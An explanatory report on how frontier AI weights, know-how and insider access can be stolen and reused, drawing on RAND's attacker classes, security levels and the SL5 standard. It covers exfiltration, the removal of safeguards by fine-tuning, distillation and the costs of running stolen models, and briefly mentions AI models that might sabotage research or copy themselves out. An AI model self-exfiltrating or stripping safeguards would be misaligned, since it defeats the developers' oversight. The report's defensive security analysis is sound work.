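# Misuse of stolen AI model weights, tools and staff after a security breach

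## What can be taken in a breach, and what it takes to reuse it

An intruder who breaches a company that develops advanced AI models may steal a trained model, software, passwords or research ideas, or may find an employee willing to help. Some of these are useful immediately, while others are worth little without many specialised chips and people who know how to use them. The harm therefore often comes some time after the theft, and in some cases the developer can still intervene before it occurs.

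### What a developer holds

A trained AI model consists mainly of its *model weights*, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer. Toner (2026) estimated in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the weights of a leading model fill a file of several terabytes. Toner, who heads a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, noted that someone who steals that file gets the model's abilities without needing the expert team or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it.

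Producing outputs from a model's weights, called *inference*, requires *serving software*, the programs that load the weights onto many chips and answer requests efficiently. Developers often add a *scaffold*, software that lets the model use tools and work through long tasks as an agent. A thief of weights also needs the architecture, the design that fixes how the weights fit together, but this is probably not a serious obstacle. RAND, a US research organisation, pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the architecture is a small piece of information that many employees have to know, and that a thief might infer it from the weights. Training code is useful mainly to someone who wants to make another model.

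Developers also keep versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, because a tester who wants to learn how well a model can hack has to let it try. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that outside evaluators and some early partners work with versions that have weaker limits on hacking, and that partners with access to the company's model Claude Mythos 5 use it without those limits. A stolen login for such a version would be worth more to a criminal than one for the public product. Thieves can take logins of either kind, along with the digital keys that let a program use a model over the internet.

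Thieves can also take know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines *algorithmic insights* as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These include scaffolds and ways of training a model, improving it after training, and running it cheaply. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months. Toner told the senators that such secrets often amount to a few sentences and frequently move between companies when researchers change jobs. Some of what those researchers know is *tacit knowledge*, skill that people gain by practice and that documents do not fully convey. A thief with an engineer's notes may therefore lack the skill the engineer gained by keeping a large training run going through weeks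 of hardware failures.

Toner's list of valuables also includes training data and chip designs. Stolen chip designs are of little use without access to a leading-edge chip factory, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, operates nearly all of those.

### Four outcomes of a breach

If an adversary copies the weights, the developer cannot take them back. The closest public parallel is the *open-weight model*, a model whose weights its developer has published for anyone to download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have rolled back gpt-oss-120b this way, because it is an open-weight model, which people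 download more than three million times a month. There is no reliable way to stop people from using copies already in circulation. Stolen weights may have only one holder at first, but the developer has no more control over them than over published weights.

*Hijacked access* means using a model through stolen accounts, keys or servers while the weights stay where they are. The developer can still cut the adversary off by banning the account, replacing the key or shutting the intruder out of the server, which leaves the adversary with only the outputs already collected. But someone has to notice the misuse first, and may have to do so repeatedly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once; when the company banned one account in such a network, another took its place. An intruder using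 an employee's account may also avoid the filters that apply to customers. As of August 2026, Anthropic was still building controls to keep its own staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

Many of those fraudulent accounts were used for *distillation*, which means training one model on another model's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones, but a rival can use the same technique to copy abilities it did not develop. Anthropic called more than 16 million such exchanges attacks and attributed them to three Chinese AI companies. RAND included distillation in its list of ways to steal weights because its study covered mimicry as well as theft, but the weights never leave the developer's servers. The copier still has to train its own model, and, as Toner argued, distillation only lets it speed up or skip some phases of that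 work.

A thief can also take the developer's software in a breach. The developer cannot recall copied code, but it can disable a scaffold that sends its requests to a hosted model by revoking the access key. If the thief connects the scaffold to an open-weight model instead, it works again, perhaps less well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out this kind of theft as one that small groups could exploit, since scaffolds and methods of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model to change its behaviour) are cheap to apply and can make publicly available models considerably more capable. Beyond revoking keys, the developer can do little more than replace any passwords the code contained and repair any flaws it revealed.

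The remaining outcome involves an *insider*, someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, who misuses it or whom an adversary forces to misuse it. RAND's list of methods includes bribery, extortion and placing agents as job candidates. Once the developer finds out, it can close the insider's accounts within minutes, but it can do nothing about what the insider remembers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's judgements of their answers. An adversary that had learned the method before its publication would not have gained a model to run, but could have improved every model it trained from then on. Such a secret is very valuable to a laboratory with chips, data and engineers, but a criminal gang without them could only sell it to someone better equipped.

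### Which safeguards survive the copying

*External safeguards* run on the developer's servers, outside the model. They include monitoring, account bans, and filters on inputs and outputs. Anthropic, for instance, runs programs that check the inputs and outputs of its released models in real time and block requests for things like malware. A copy of the weights includes none of these safeguards, so a thief doesn't have to defeat them. A thief who also stole the filter software could leave it off.

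*Built-in safeguards* are part of the weights, so the thief gets them too. In most cases, the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports that open models complied far more often once such safeguards were removed, and answered just as accurately. The models had the dangerous ability all along, and the training had mainly kept them from using it. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make them laborious to remove.

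How hard a safeguard is to undo depends on its type. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, called the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless". That is correct for filters and nearly correct for refusals, but too strong for the other main built-in safeguard, which is leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The thief then has to teach the model something it never learned. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which such filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological weapons risks, though they also cite one in which it failed. Nobody has shown how to do the same for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

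### From theft to use

For an adversary who wants to use a stolen model, the work falls into five steps: obtain, move, run, adapt and operate at scale.

To obtain the weights, an attacker needs access to a system that can read them, whether through a software flaw, a stolen login or an insider. Developers can make this harder by reducing the number of ways in. Anthropic reports that it has cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to such systems.

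An attacker needs bandwidth to copy model weights out of a system without permission, which security engineers call *exfiltration*. The size of the file helps the defender because it slows the transfer. Five terabytes takes about eleven hours to copy at one gigabit per second, and nearly two months at one megabyte per second. Defenders can therefore slow a theft with an *egress limit*, a cap on how much data may leave a server or data centre in a given time. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers an attacker who has already reached the unencrypted weights on a server but still has to send them out over the network. It assumes that part of the file is worth far less than the whole, so interrupting the transfer halfway would prevent most of the loss. An insider in the building might avoid the network by carrying out a storage drive.

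To run the model, the thief needs chips, serving software, and engineers who can make them work together. A file of several terabytes does not fit in the memory of any single chip, so the thief must split it across several chips joined by fast connections. Free serving software exists for open-weight models, but it may need modification to run a secret model with an unusual design.

*Adapting* a stolen model means removing its refusals, fine-tuning it for a particular job or fitting it with a new scaffold. This requires suitable data and people with machine-learning experience, but far less computing power than the original training. An adversary who is satisfied with the model as it is can skip this step.

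*Operating at scale* means running many copies of the model at once, for example as a large team of agents. More copies require more chips, electricity and staff, which makes the operation harder to hide. But many harmful aims do not require scale. A thief who wants to break into a single bank may need only a small installation for a few weeks.

The other outcomes of a breach change this sequence considerably. A hijacker uses the developer's own machines, so it doesn't need to move weights or buy chips. Its scale is limited mainly by the risk that heavy use will attract attention. Know-how is easier to steal than weights but harder to use. An adversary can obtain an insight in a conversation and move it in someone's memory, but it then has to train a model before it has anything to run.

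### Adversaries and what they want

RAND ranks attackers by operational capacity, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. An attacker's motive is separate from capacity and largely determines which of the five steps they have to complete.

Hijacked access suits criminals who want money, because they can resell it or use it for fraud and intrusion without buying hardware. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) argues that the larger danger from AI comes less from new exploits than from the help it gives throughout an attack, which lets an adversary work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. If a gang did obtain weights, it could also demand a ransom for not publishing them, without ever running the model.

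Rival companies want to catch up without paying the full cost of research. Know-how and training data serve this purpose well, as do the outputs of a competitor's models, which a company can collect through what look like ordinary customer accounts. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* covers a joint advisory in which three US agencies, including the FBI, accuse Chinese companies of routing millions of requests to American models through different accounts and platforms.

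States may want a model for espionage, cyber operations or military work, or to help their own companies. They are the adversaries most likely to have everything needed for the five steps. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) relayed a December 2026 *Financial Times* report that cited security assessments. Those assessments found serious gaps in OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences against hackers linked to China and other countries.

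Ideological leakers want to publish the model, either because they believe powerful models should belong to everyone or because they want to expose the developer. They only have to put the file online. Other people can then run and adapt the model, and the developer faces every kind of adversary at once, including those who could never have broken in themselves.

### Kinds of evidence

Expert assessments are evidence of which attacks are feasible, and for whom. RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 study, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20. Some of these experts know of operations that the public does not, which is why they were asked, but their ratings are still judgements, not counts. Engineering estimates of the cost of running a stolen model are only as good as their assumptions about its size and the hardware. A controlled experiment can show whether a technique works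 on a particular model under stated conditions, but not whether anyone would use it, and a result from a small open model may not carry over to a large secret one.

Incident records can show whether something has ever happened, but they are poor evidence of how often, since many national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. Court cases give details of what particular insiders took and for whom, but only for people who were caught and charged. The companies themselves are the main source on current defences, and they choose what to disclose. An outside review checks their accounts to the extent that the reviewers saw the real systems and were free to publish what they found.

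## Expert assessments of how weights and know-how get stolen

RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* defined the five classes of attacker and five matching levels of protection that later work on AI theft has used. The researchers relied on expert judgement because they had few thefts to examine. By mid-2024, only one leading model of its day, or arguably two, had leaked irreversibly.

RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six came from national-security agencies and six from the wider information-security industry. The other six were a mix of insider-threat specialists and independent AI experts who had once worked at frontier developers.

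RAND listed 38 *attack vectors*, or routes by which an attacker could get closer to the weights. The team included a route if it found a real case of its use against some digital system, if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public, or if most of those who commented thought it new but likely to work. The list therefore reflects attacks on targets such as a bank, an airport and a government department more than attacks on AI companies.

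The routes fall into nine categories. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising existing credentials such as passwords, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a poorly protected backup. The fifth is attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model's weights from its answers. The others are unusual access to data or networks (wiretaps, or reading the signals that electronic equipment gives off), physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and *human intelligence*, which means recruiting, pressuring or planting people.

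### Attackers and what they can do

RAND defined its attacker classes by the size of a single operation. Each security level is the protection needed against the attacker class with the same number.

| Class | Rough size of one operation | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
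| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities | SL5 |

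The same state can appear in two rows because the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Insiders share a class with criminal gangs because defending against either takes about the same investment, although the defences differ.

The experts then scored how feasible each route was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND drafted estimates from their first answers, showed them the drafts, and held workshops where they could argue with one another. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. The published figures are rounded summaries of opinion, and RAND overruled anyone who called a route infeasible for attackers who had demonstrably used it. This is a selection:

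| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Known flaws in software that the target has not updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Less secure copies of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tampering with outside code that the developer uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
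| Bribery | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Reconstructing weights from answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Amateurs have few options, with only about ten of the 38 routes scoring above 1 for them and none above 3. At OC3, bribery and extortion both jump from 1 to 4. For the most capable states, about half the routes score the maximum of 5. Several of the routes that only states can use involve little hacking, such as planting an employee or gaining leverage over a company through investments that look innocent. Some tools are also cheaper than defenders tend to assume. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device.

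A score of 5 means that one operation against an average technology company with only SL1 defences would very probably make real progress towards the weights, though it might not obtain them. A well-defended developer should do better. However, a developer that faces many attempts can have its weights stolen even through a route with a low score.

The scores also rank attack routes but do not estimate how often attacks occur, so a security chief cannot use them to predict how many attempted bribes to expect in a year. Outsiders cannot check scores that rest partly on the experts' knowledge of secret operations.

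The experts largely agreed on ordinary hacking and on what OC1 to OC3 attackers could do. Their views differed most widely on OC4 and OC5, the most dangerous attackers, especially on leaked electronic signals and how many unknown software flaws a state has stockpiled. Most agreed that nobody knew much about attacks specific to AI.

RAND's assessment mostly stops at the moment of theft. A short passage on what comes afterwards names two requirements, computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, and the study leaves plans for limiting the harm outside its scope. The claim that misuse would be easy after a theft therefore isn't based on a structured exercise, as the experts' views on how an attacker would get in are.

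### What the five security levels require

RAND generally assigned each defence to the lowest security level at which the matching attackers could use the route it blocks, then adjusted the assignments with the experts. SL1 amounts to using modern cloud services and standard security products sensibly. At SL2, the developer applies good industry practice everywhere, keeps the weights on servers rather than laptops, and pays outsiders to test its defences. RAND assumed honest staff at SL2, although it considered insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

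SL3 is the first level designed to guard against insiders. The developer reduces the number of people who can reach the weights, and the rest work through software that lets them use the model but makes it hard to copy. SL4 moves crucial protections from software into hardware, including a limit on outgoing data built into the hardware that stores the weights, and *confidential computing*, which shields data even while a chip is processing it. At SL5, the weights are kept on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national-security community.

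Experts disagreed sharply about two of these measures. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Supporters of egress limits considered them extremely useful and nearly free, but opponents thought they would fail to stop theft and would severely hamper legitimate use. Engineers can test the claims about egress limits, unlike most of what the experts disputed.

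### Why know-how is harder to guard

An algorithmic insight, unlike a file of weights, may fit into a few sentences, and some of the most valuable insights are among the shortest. Participants in RAND's later study, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, said that an idea as important as the *transformer*, the design behind most modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The researchers found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect.

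Besides size, they name three properties that determine how exposed an insight is: how many people need it for their work, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. Most insights are exposed in at least one of these ways. A training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in the memory of the people who wrote it, and a thief needs only one of the three. The SL2 rule that keeps weights off laptops eliminates a whole group of attacks with little effort. No comparable rule exists for ideas, because researchers have to write them down, discuss them and put them on screens. A company's own AI tools can make this worse. For example, a coding assistant that can read every project may reveal one team's methods to someone on another team who has no right to see them.

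Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their study in July 2026, but most of the evidence dates from May 2025. Twenty experts took part, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco and ten remotely. Two weeks before the workshop, the researchers sent participants definitions and worksheets for rating how feasible each route was and how well each defence would work. The workshop followed Chatham House rules, which let people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Eight experts also gave 45-minute interviews. The worksheets asked for yes-or-no ratings, which the researchers combined into a five-point scale. They then, in effect, subtracted the defences' strength from the attackers' ability and used these "gap scores" to find security levels that were too weak or too strict.

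Security engineers and security managers made up the largest part of the panel. Three participants specialised in human intelligence and three in hardware, but only one in AI research. The panel was therefore better placed to judge how secrets leak than what a given secret is worth or how much a restriction would slow a laboratory down. Readers also cannot compare the individual routes by which secrets leak, although they can do so for weights. The paper refers them to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix covers how to divide up secrets and contains no scores.

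### Why people are the main risk

The later study lists 44 routes in the same nine categories. Its authors carried 38 over from the work on weights, some with substantial changes, and added six:

- former employees, who take what they know with them
- elicitation, in which a spy draws out secrets through seemingly innocent conversation
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it, for example with a hidden microphone
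- "shoulder surfing", or reading someone's screen in person
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets

Only the last of these is a technical attack on AI. In the others somebody listens, looks or remembers.

The experts rated human and organisational routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The earlier scores put bribery out of reach for OC1 and OC2, and the results differ partly because the thief is after different things. An amateur cannot afford to bribe an engineer to smuggle out a huge file, but can pick up know-how by talking to the same engineer at a conference dinner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that the routes open to everyone, such as exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and careless former staff, take little skill because they rely on the defender's mistakes.

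Such mistakes are likely in AI research, because its culture rewards open discussion and researchers may not realise which details their employer considers secret. They also work at home, in shared offices and while travelling, where nobody controls who is nearby. The study cites a 2016 experiment by the Ponemon Institute, in which friendly hackers walked through 46 companies in eight countries and tried to pick up sensitive information by looking. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, about half of which took less than 15 minutes. These were not AI companies, and sensitive information covers much more than research breakthroughs. An amateur who glimpses a training trick would also have to recognise it. The result therefore supports the claim that secrets are easy to observe, but gives little idea of how often a valuable one would reach somebody able to use it.

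### Compartmentalisation and its cost

Since a company cannot lock an idea in one place, the experts mainly recommended *compartmentalisation*, which means dividing secrets among separate groups so that no single person or stolen account can reveal everything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based five *insight security levels* (ISL1 to ISL5) on it. Each adds to the protections for weights at the corresponding level, though a company may choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

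They illustrate the levels with a fictional employee, Dr Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has found a recipe for training models with far less computing power, and she needs to know how well it works with different data. At ISL1 the company has secure logins and monitors its computers for intruders, but she can open the recipe herself, and so can anyone who steals her password. At ISL2 her manager asks the other team, whose leader sends a summary. Staff respect the boundary between teams only out of custom and good sense. The company also trains staff to expect spies and has a formal procedure for departing staff.

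Under ISL3, the custom becomes a formal system. Each compartment has a codename, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. Dr Chen gets a summary with the techniques removed. The channel used to send it records the transfer and raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged material. The company screens new employees, looks for unusual behaviour on its network and bans personal devices from this work.

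At ISL4, two people must approve her request. Each compartment has separate encryption keys, so an intruder who controls every server in her team learns nothing about the recipe. Her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her as the source of a leak. Staff need approval for foreign travel, and those with the most sensitive access must disclose relationships that someone could use to coerce them. At ISL5, she does not know who works on the recipe. An administrative office passes on her question, a security officer reviews the answer, and two people supervise its delivery to her on a storage device. Employees do all such work in shielded buildings and may have to live on site.

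An attacker must therefore start afresh with every compartment. A foreign state's spy in Dr Chen's team would know only what her team knows. Compartments can also slow the company's research, which often advances when someone combines ideas from different areas, because ISL5 forbids people in its most sensitive compartments from working in more than one. Even at ISL3, Dr Chen must plan around a summary that someone else wrote, without seeing what they left out.

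The experts broadly agreed about ISL1 and ISL2, which cost little and which many developers may already have in place. ISL3 resembles what defence contractors do. Above ISL3, the experts argued mainly about whether the protection was worth the disruption. Neither side disputed that the threat was real or that strict measures were expensive. Some participants with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential. An outsider cannot tell whether the intelligence veterans know of attacks that their colleagues have never seen, or are recommending these measures because they were standard in their old profession.

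### A standard for the highest level

RAND presented its levels as rough benchmarks and warned against treating them as a standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), of the SL5 Task Force, have since written the first version of a standard for the top level, SL5. The task force is a non-profit project with about 50 participants from AI companies, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and the security field. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is an *overlay*, a set of additions and adjustments to an existing catalogue of security controls published by NIST, the US standards agency. It contains 43 controls in ten families. Version 0.1 appeared in March 2026, with an update in June, and the target is for AI infrastructure to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

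This version concentrates on buildings, hardware and people, which take years to prepare. *Security Architecture*, one part of the standard, adopts a subset of the rules that US intelligence agencies follow for rooms where they handle secret material. These cover entry, protected transmission and the signals that equipment gives off. The standard divides the site into Red Zones, where people and machines may handle protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. All equipment belonging to the protected network must be inside the Red Zones, along with every place from which someone can use it. Companies also have to plan hardware purchases years in advance. Vetting staff to government standards is slow too, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may one day need cleared employees to start early.

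FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a separate analysis, suggests that this work fills a gap. It found that current data-centre standards rarely require enough protection against leaked signals except at classified sites, and it too recommended building on an established baseline such as NIST's.

Another part of the standard, *Threat Model*, extends protection beyond weights to research and software that could help an adversary build a comparable model, and to the inputs and outputs of the most capable models. It also treats an AI model that might sabotage research or copy itself outside the organization's systems as a kind of insider.

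The SL5 Task Force (2026) wants American developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but does not ask them to operate at that level now. This works only if someone pays for the shielded buildings years before the decision. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project's page, acknowledges that current best practice falls short of SL5. On the present course, it says, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI can automate AI research, which may be too late for the models that most need it.

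The standard should not count as independent support for RAND's conclusions, because it takes its definition of SL5 from the 2024 study. The two RAND studies also share an author, Sella Nevo, who has separately proposed a national programme to reach the same level. These sources show that one influential group of specialists agrees on what strong security would require. Nobody has yet tested a complete SL5 system against the attackers it is meant to stop.

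### Can a file in daily use be kept from a determined state?

Some of the experts in RAND's 2024 study thought no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. There are good reasons for this view. To earn money from a model, a company has to load the weights onto many chips that answer requests from the internet all day, and employ people to keep those chips running. RAND conceded that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a capable and determined state. Intruders have also breached US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme, which took security far more seriously than most companies do. And a state that has already built its tools and networks can reuse them, so its next operation costs much less than a defender might expect.

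Customers need only a model's answers, and few employees need the weights themselves. A developer can therefore keep the weights behind hardware that lets out only answers, at a limited rate, which would make copying the whole file slow and easy to notice.

States also have to choose their targets, because even a leading cyber power can run only a few top-priority operations. A developer that can stop OC4 operations is safe from most of what such a power does in a year, and forces it to use one of those few operations to get through. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a programme that makes a similar distinction. It would protect AI systems from the overwhelming majority of attackers, and give the United States the option of stopping the most capable states if that becomes strategically important. Even RAND's definition of SL5 requires only that a system could "plausibly be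 claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

The sceptics are probably right about any system that a company could have bought in 2024, but their objection is a weak argument against trying, because security can be worthwhile without stopping everyone. Protecting weights in daily use from the strongest attackers depends largely on hardware that RAND said still had to be developed. RAND had in mind something like a *hardware security module*, a tamper-resistant device that uses a secret key without revealing it, but adapted to run AI models. This reply to the sceptics is much less convincing for know-how, since no device can limit what a researcher remembers. The closest substitutes are the travel restrictions and on-site housing of ISL5, which a company would have to persuade its researchers to accept.

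## Estimates of what it costs to run a stolen model and what it is worth

RAND's 2024 study gave no figures for the computing power a thief would need to run a stolen model. An estimate is now possible because anyone with enough chips can run the largest open-weight models of 2026 and publish how they perform. Leading developers keep the size of their closed models secret, so estimates have to use open models as proxies.

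### Memory for one running copy

A model runs at a practical speed only when all its weights fit in the fast memory of the chips that run it. The memory needed, in bytes, is the number of parameters (the learned numbers) times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 1 TB. A server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips, each with 141 GB of memory, holds 1.13 TB.

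That leaves 16 GB per chip for everything else, chiefly the *key-value cache*, the working memory that stores what the model has processed so far. Each conversation needs its own share of this cache, so one server can run the model, but only for a few users at a time or with fairly short texts.

How many chips the thief needs depends as much on the number format as on the model's size. The same trillion parameters take up 2 TB at 16 bits, which is too much for one such server, and 0.5 TB at 4 bits, which just fits on four chips. A 5 TB file, in line with Toner's "several terabytes", would fill 36 chips with the weights alone, so the thief would need five servers.

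A user on Moonshot AI's page for Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, described running it on two servers with a total of 16 H200s. The model comes in a 4-bit format and takes up 1.56 TB. The weights filled about 103 GB of each chip's memory and left 8 GB for the cache, enough for roughly 309,000 *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write. The system wrote 16.8 tokens a second when handling one request, which is faster than most people read, but fewer than three a second for each request when handling 54 at once. The user blamed the low speed on the H200's lack of circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, which forces the software to convert the numbers during computation.

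Skilled engineers can get far more out of weak chips. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes running a Chinese open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters on the H20, a chip that NVIDIA slowed down to sell in China under US export rules. One server with eight H20s generated 271 tokens a second for a single user. The best published figure for NVIDIA's much newer B300 was 383.7, although the B300 has about 46 times the peak computing speed in the number formats used. Generating text for one user depends heavily on how fast a chip can read weights from memory, and the B300 reads memory only 1.67 times as fast.

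The H20 server had memory for only one million-token request at a time. Its speed depended on *speculative decoding*, in which a small helper model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them. To reach that speed, a thief would have to steal or train a helper that matched the stolen model.

### From one copy to thousands of agents

An agent is harder to serve than a chat user because it sends repeated requests, each with a longer record of its own work. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a benchmark for this workload, which replays recorded sessions of coding agents fixing problems in public software. The sessions have up to 200 turns each, and the average request is about 27,000 tokens. The benchmark counts how many agents a system can serve at once without falling below a set speed.

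NVIDIA has published results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro at a target of 30 tokens a second per agent. Scaling them up to 10,000 simultaneous agents gives these totals:

| Chip | Agents per chip | Chips for 10,000 agents | Power for those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 (newer) | 57.5 | 174 | 0.16 MW |
| H200 (older) | 1.4 | about 7,100 | 3.8 MW |

The power figures leave out cooling, networking and ordinary processors. The GB300 performs so well partly because its makers link 72 chips in one rack tightly enough for the chips to share the model. One full rack would serve about 4,100 agents.

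The H200 figure is probably too pessimistic. NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200s and warned that they might have more room for improvement. Results from LMSYS suggest that they have a lot. Each of its H20s, which compute more slowly than H200s, handled 32 short requests at once at about 22 tokens a second each, or four requests of a million tokens at about 44. At those rates, 10,000 agents would need about 300 to 2,500 H20s to write the answers, plus other chips to read the inputs. An adversary with old chips might therefore need a few hundred or several thousand, depending largely on how good its engineers are.

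Renting is affordable at the smaller scales. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* puts the retail price of renting a B300 at $4.25 an hour. The user who ran Kimi K3 on H200s says the model is intended to run on eight B300s, which would cost $34 an hour, or about $24,500 a month. If GB300s rent for the same price, the 174 chips in the table would cost about $6.5 million a year. Running a closed model that needs twice as much computation per token as DeepSeek-V4-Pro would cost roughly twice that.

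### What a weights file leaves out

A file of weights is essentially a list of large tables of numbers, usually named. In the internet forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant pointed out that the tables' names and sizes already reveal a good deal, such as what the layers are and their order. The file may not reveal the fixed operations that connect the tables, because those contain no learned numbers.

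*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on that family of models, describes two details that a thief would need in addition to the weights. These models are *mixtures of experts*, in which each layer contains many sub-networks and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek changed the formula the router uses to score experts from the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), in the previous version to the square root of ln(1 + eˣ). The size of the weight tables would not reveal this change. In some early layers, the router is replaced by a predefined *hash function*, a fixed rule that chooses experts based on each token's ID number. If a thief had the weights but not this rule, the model would send tokens to the wrong experts.

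Participants in the forum discussion disagreed about how much this would slow a thief down. One suggested trying each standard function and keeping whichever gave the best results. That works for a single unknown, but ten unknowns with four options each make about a million combinations. The thief might still solve them one at a time, since language models often work despite small errors. Another participant guessed that rebuilding a model from bare tables of numbers could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas it contained. The width of that range mostly reflects how little is known. The same participant said that getting Google's open-weight model Gemma to work properly had taken a fair amount of effort, even with a paper describing it and a faulty implementation to start from.

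Thieves may rarely end up with the weights and none of the code. Several participants expected that anyone who could reach the weights could also take at least part of the code. The developer's serving code would reveal the unknown functions, the number formats and the rule for splitting text into tokens, and would probably include years of speed improvements. Stealing both is therefore much more dangerous than stealing the weights alone, even though the code is tiny compared with the weights.

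Getting a model to run takes work even with complete instructions. The Kimi K3 user had official settings and two free serving programs. One program loaded 130 GB onto each chip instead of the expected 98, which left too little memory for the cache, and adding more chips did not help. The other worked after the user fixed a networking problem and moved some temporary files. A thief with a secret model would meet similar faults but could not ask strangers for help. A scaffold is easier to get because free ones exist, though they may suit the model less well than the developer's own.

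### What different adversaries could run

A criminal group could afford to rent a single server. The rent is about $24,500 a month, far less than the $1 million that RAND assumes a criminal syndicate can spend on one operation, and a gang that hijacks other people's servers would pay no rent. Hiring engineers who can run an unfamiliar model and keep quiet about it might be harder.

For many crimes, though, a gang doesn't need to steal weights. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, a free model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The researchers gave the model security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

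A rival AI company already has chips, engineers and serving software for models of similar size, so it could run a stolen model at scale more easily than anyone else, but it would have difficulty selling access without being caught. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post by Banerjee, describes one detection method, in which the developer trains the model to react to a secret phrase and then types that phrase into any service it suspects. A rival would therefore have good reason to use the model only in-house, to write code or to produce training data for its own models. Producing training data this way is distillation, but the developer could not stop it by banning customer accounts.

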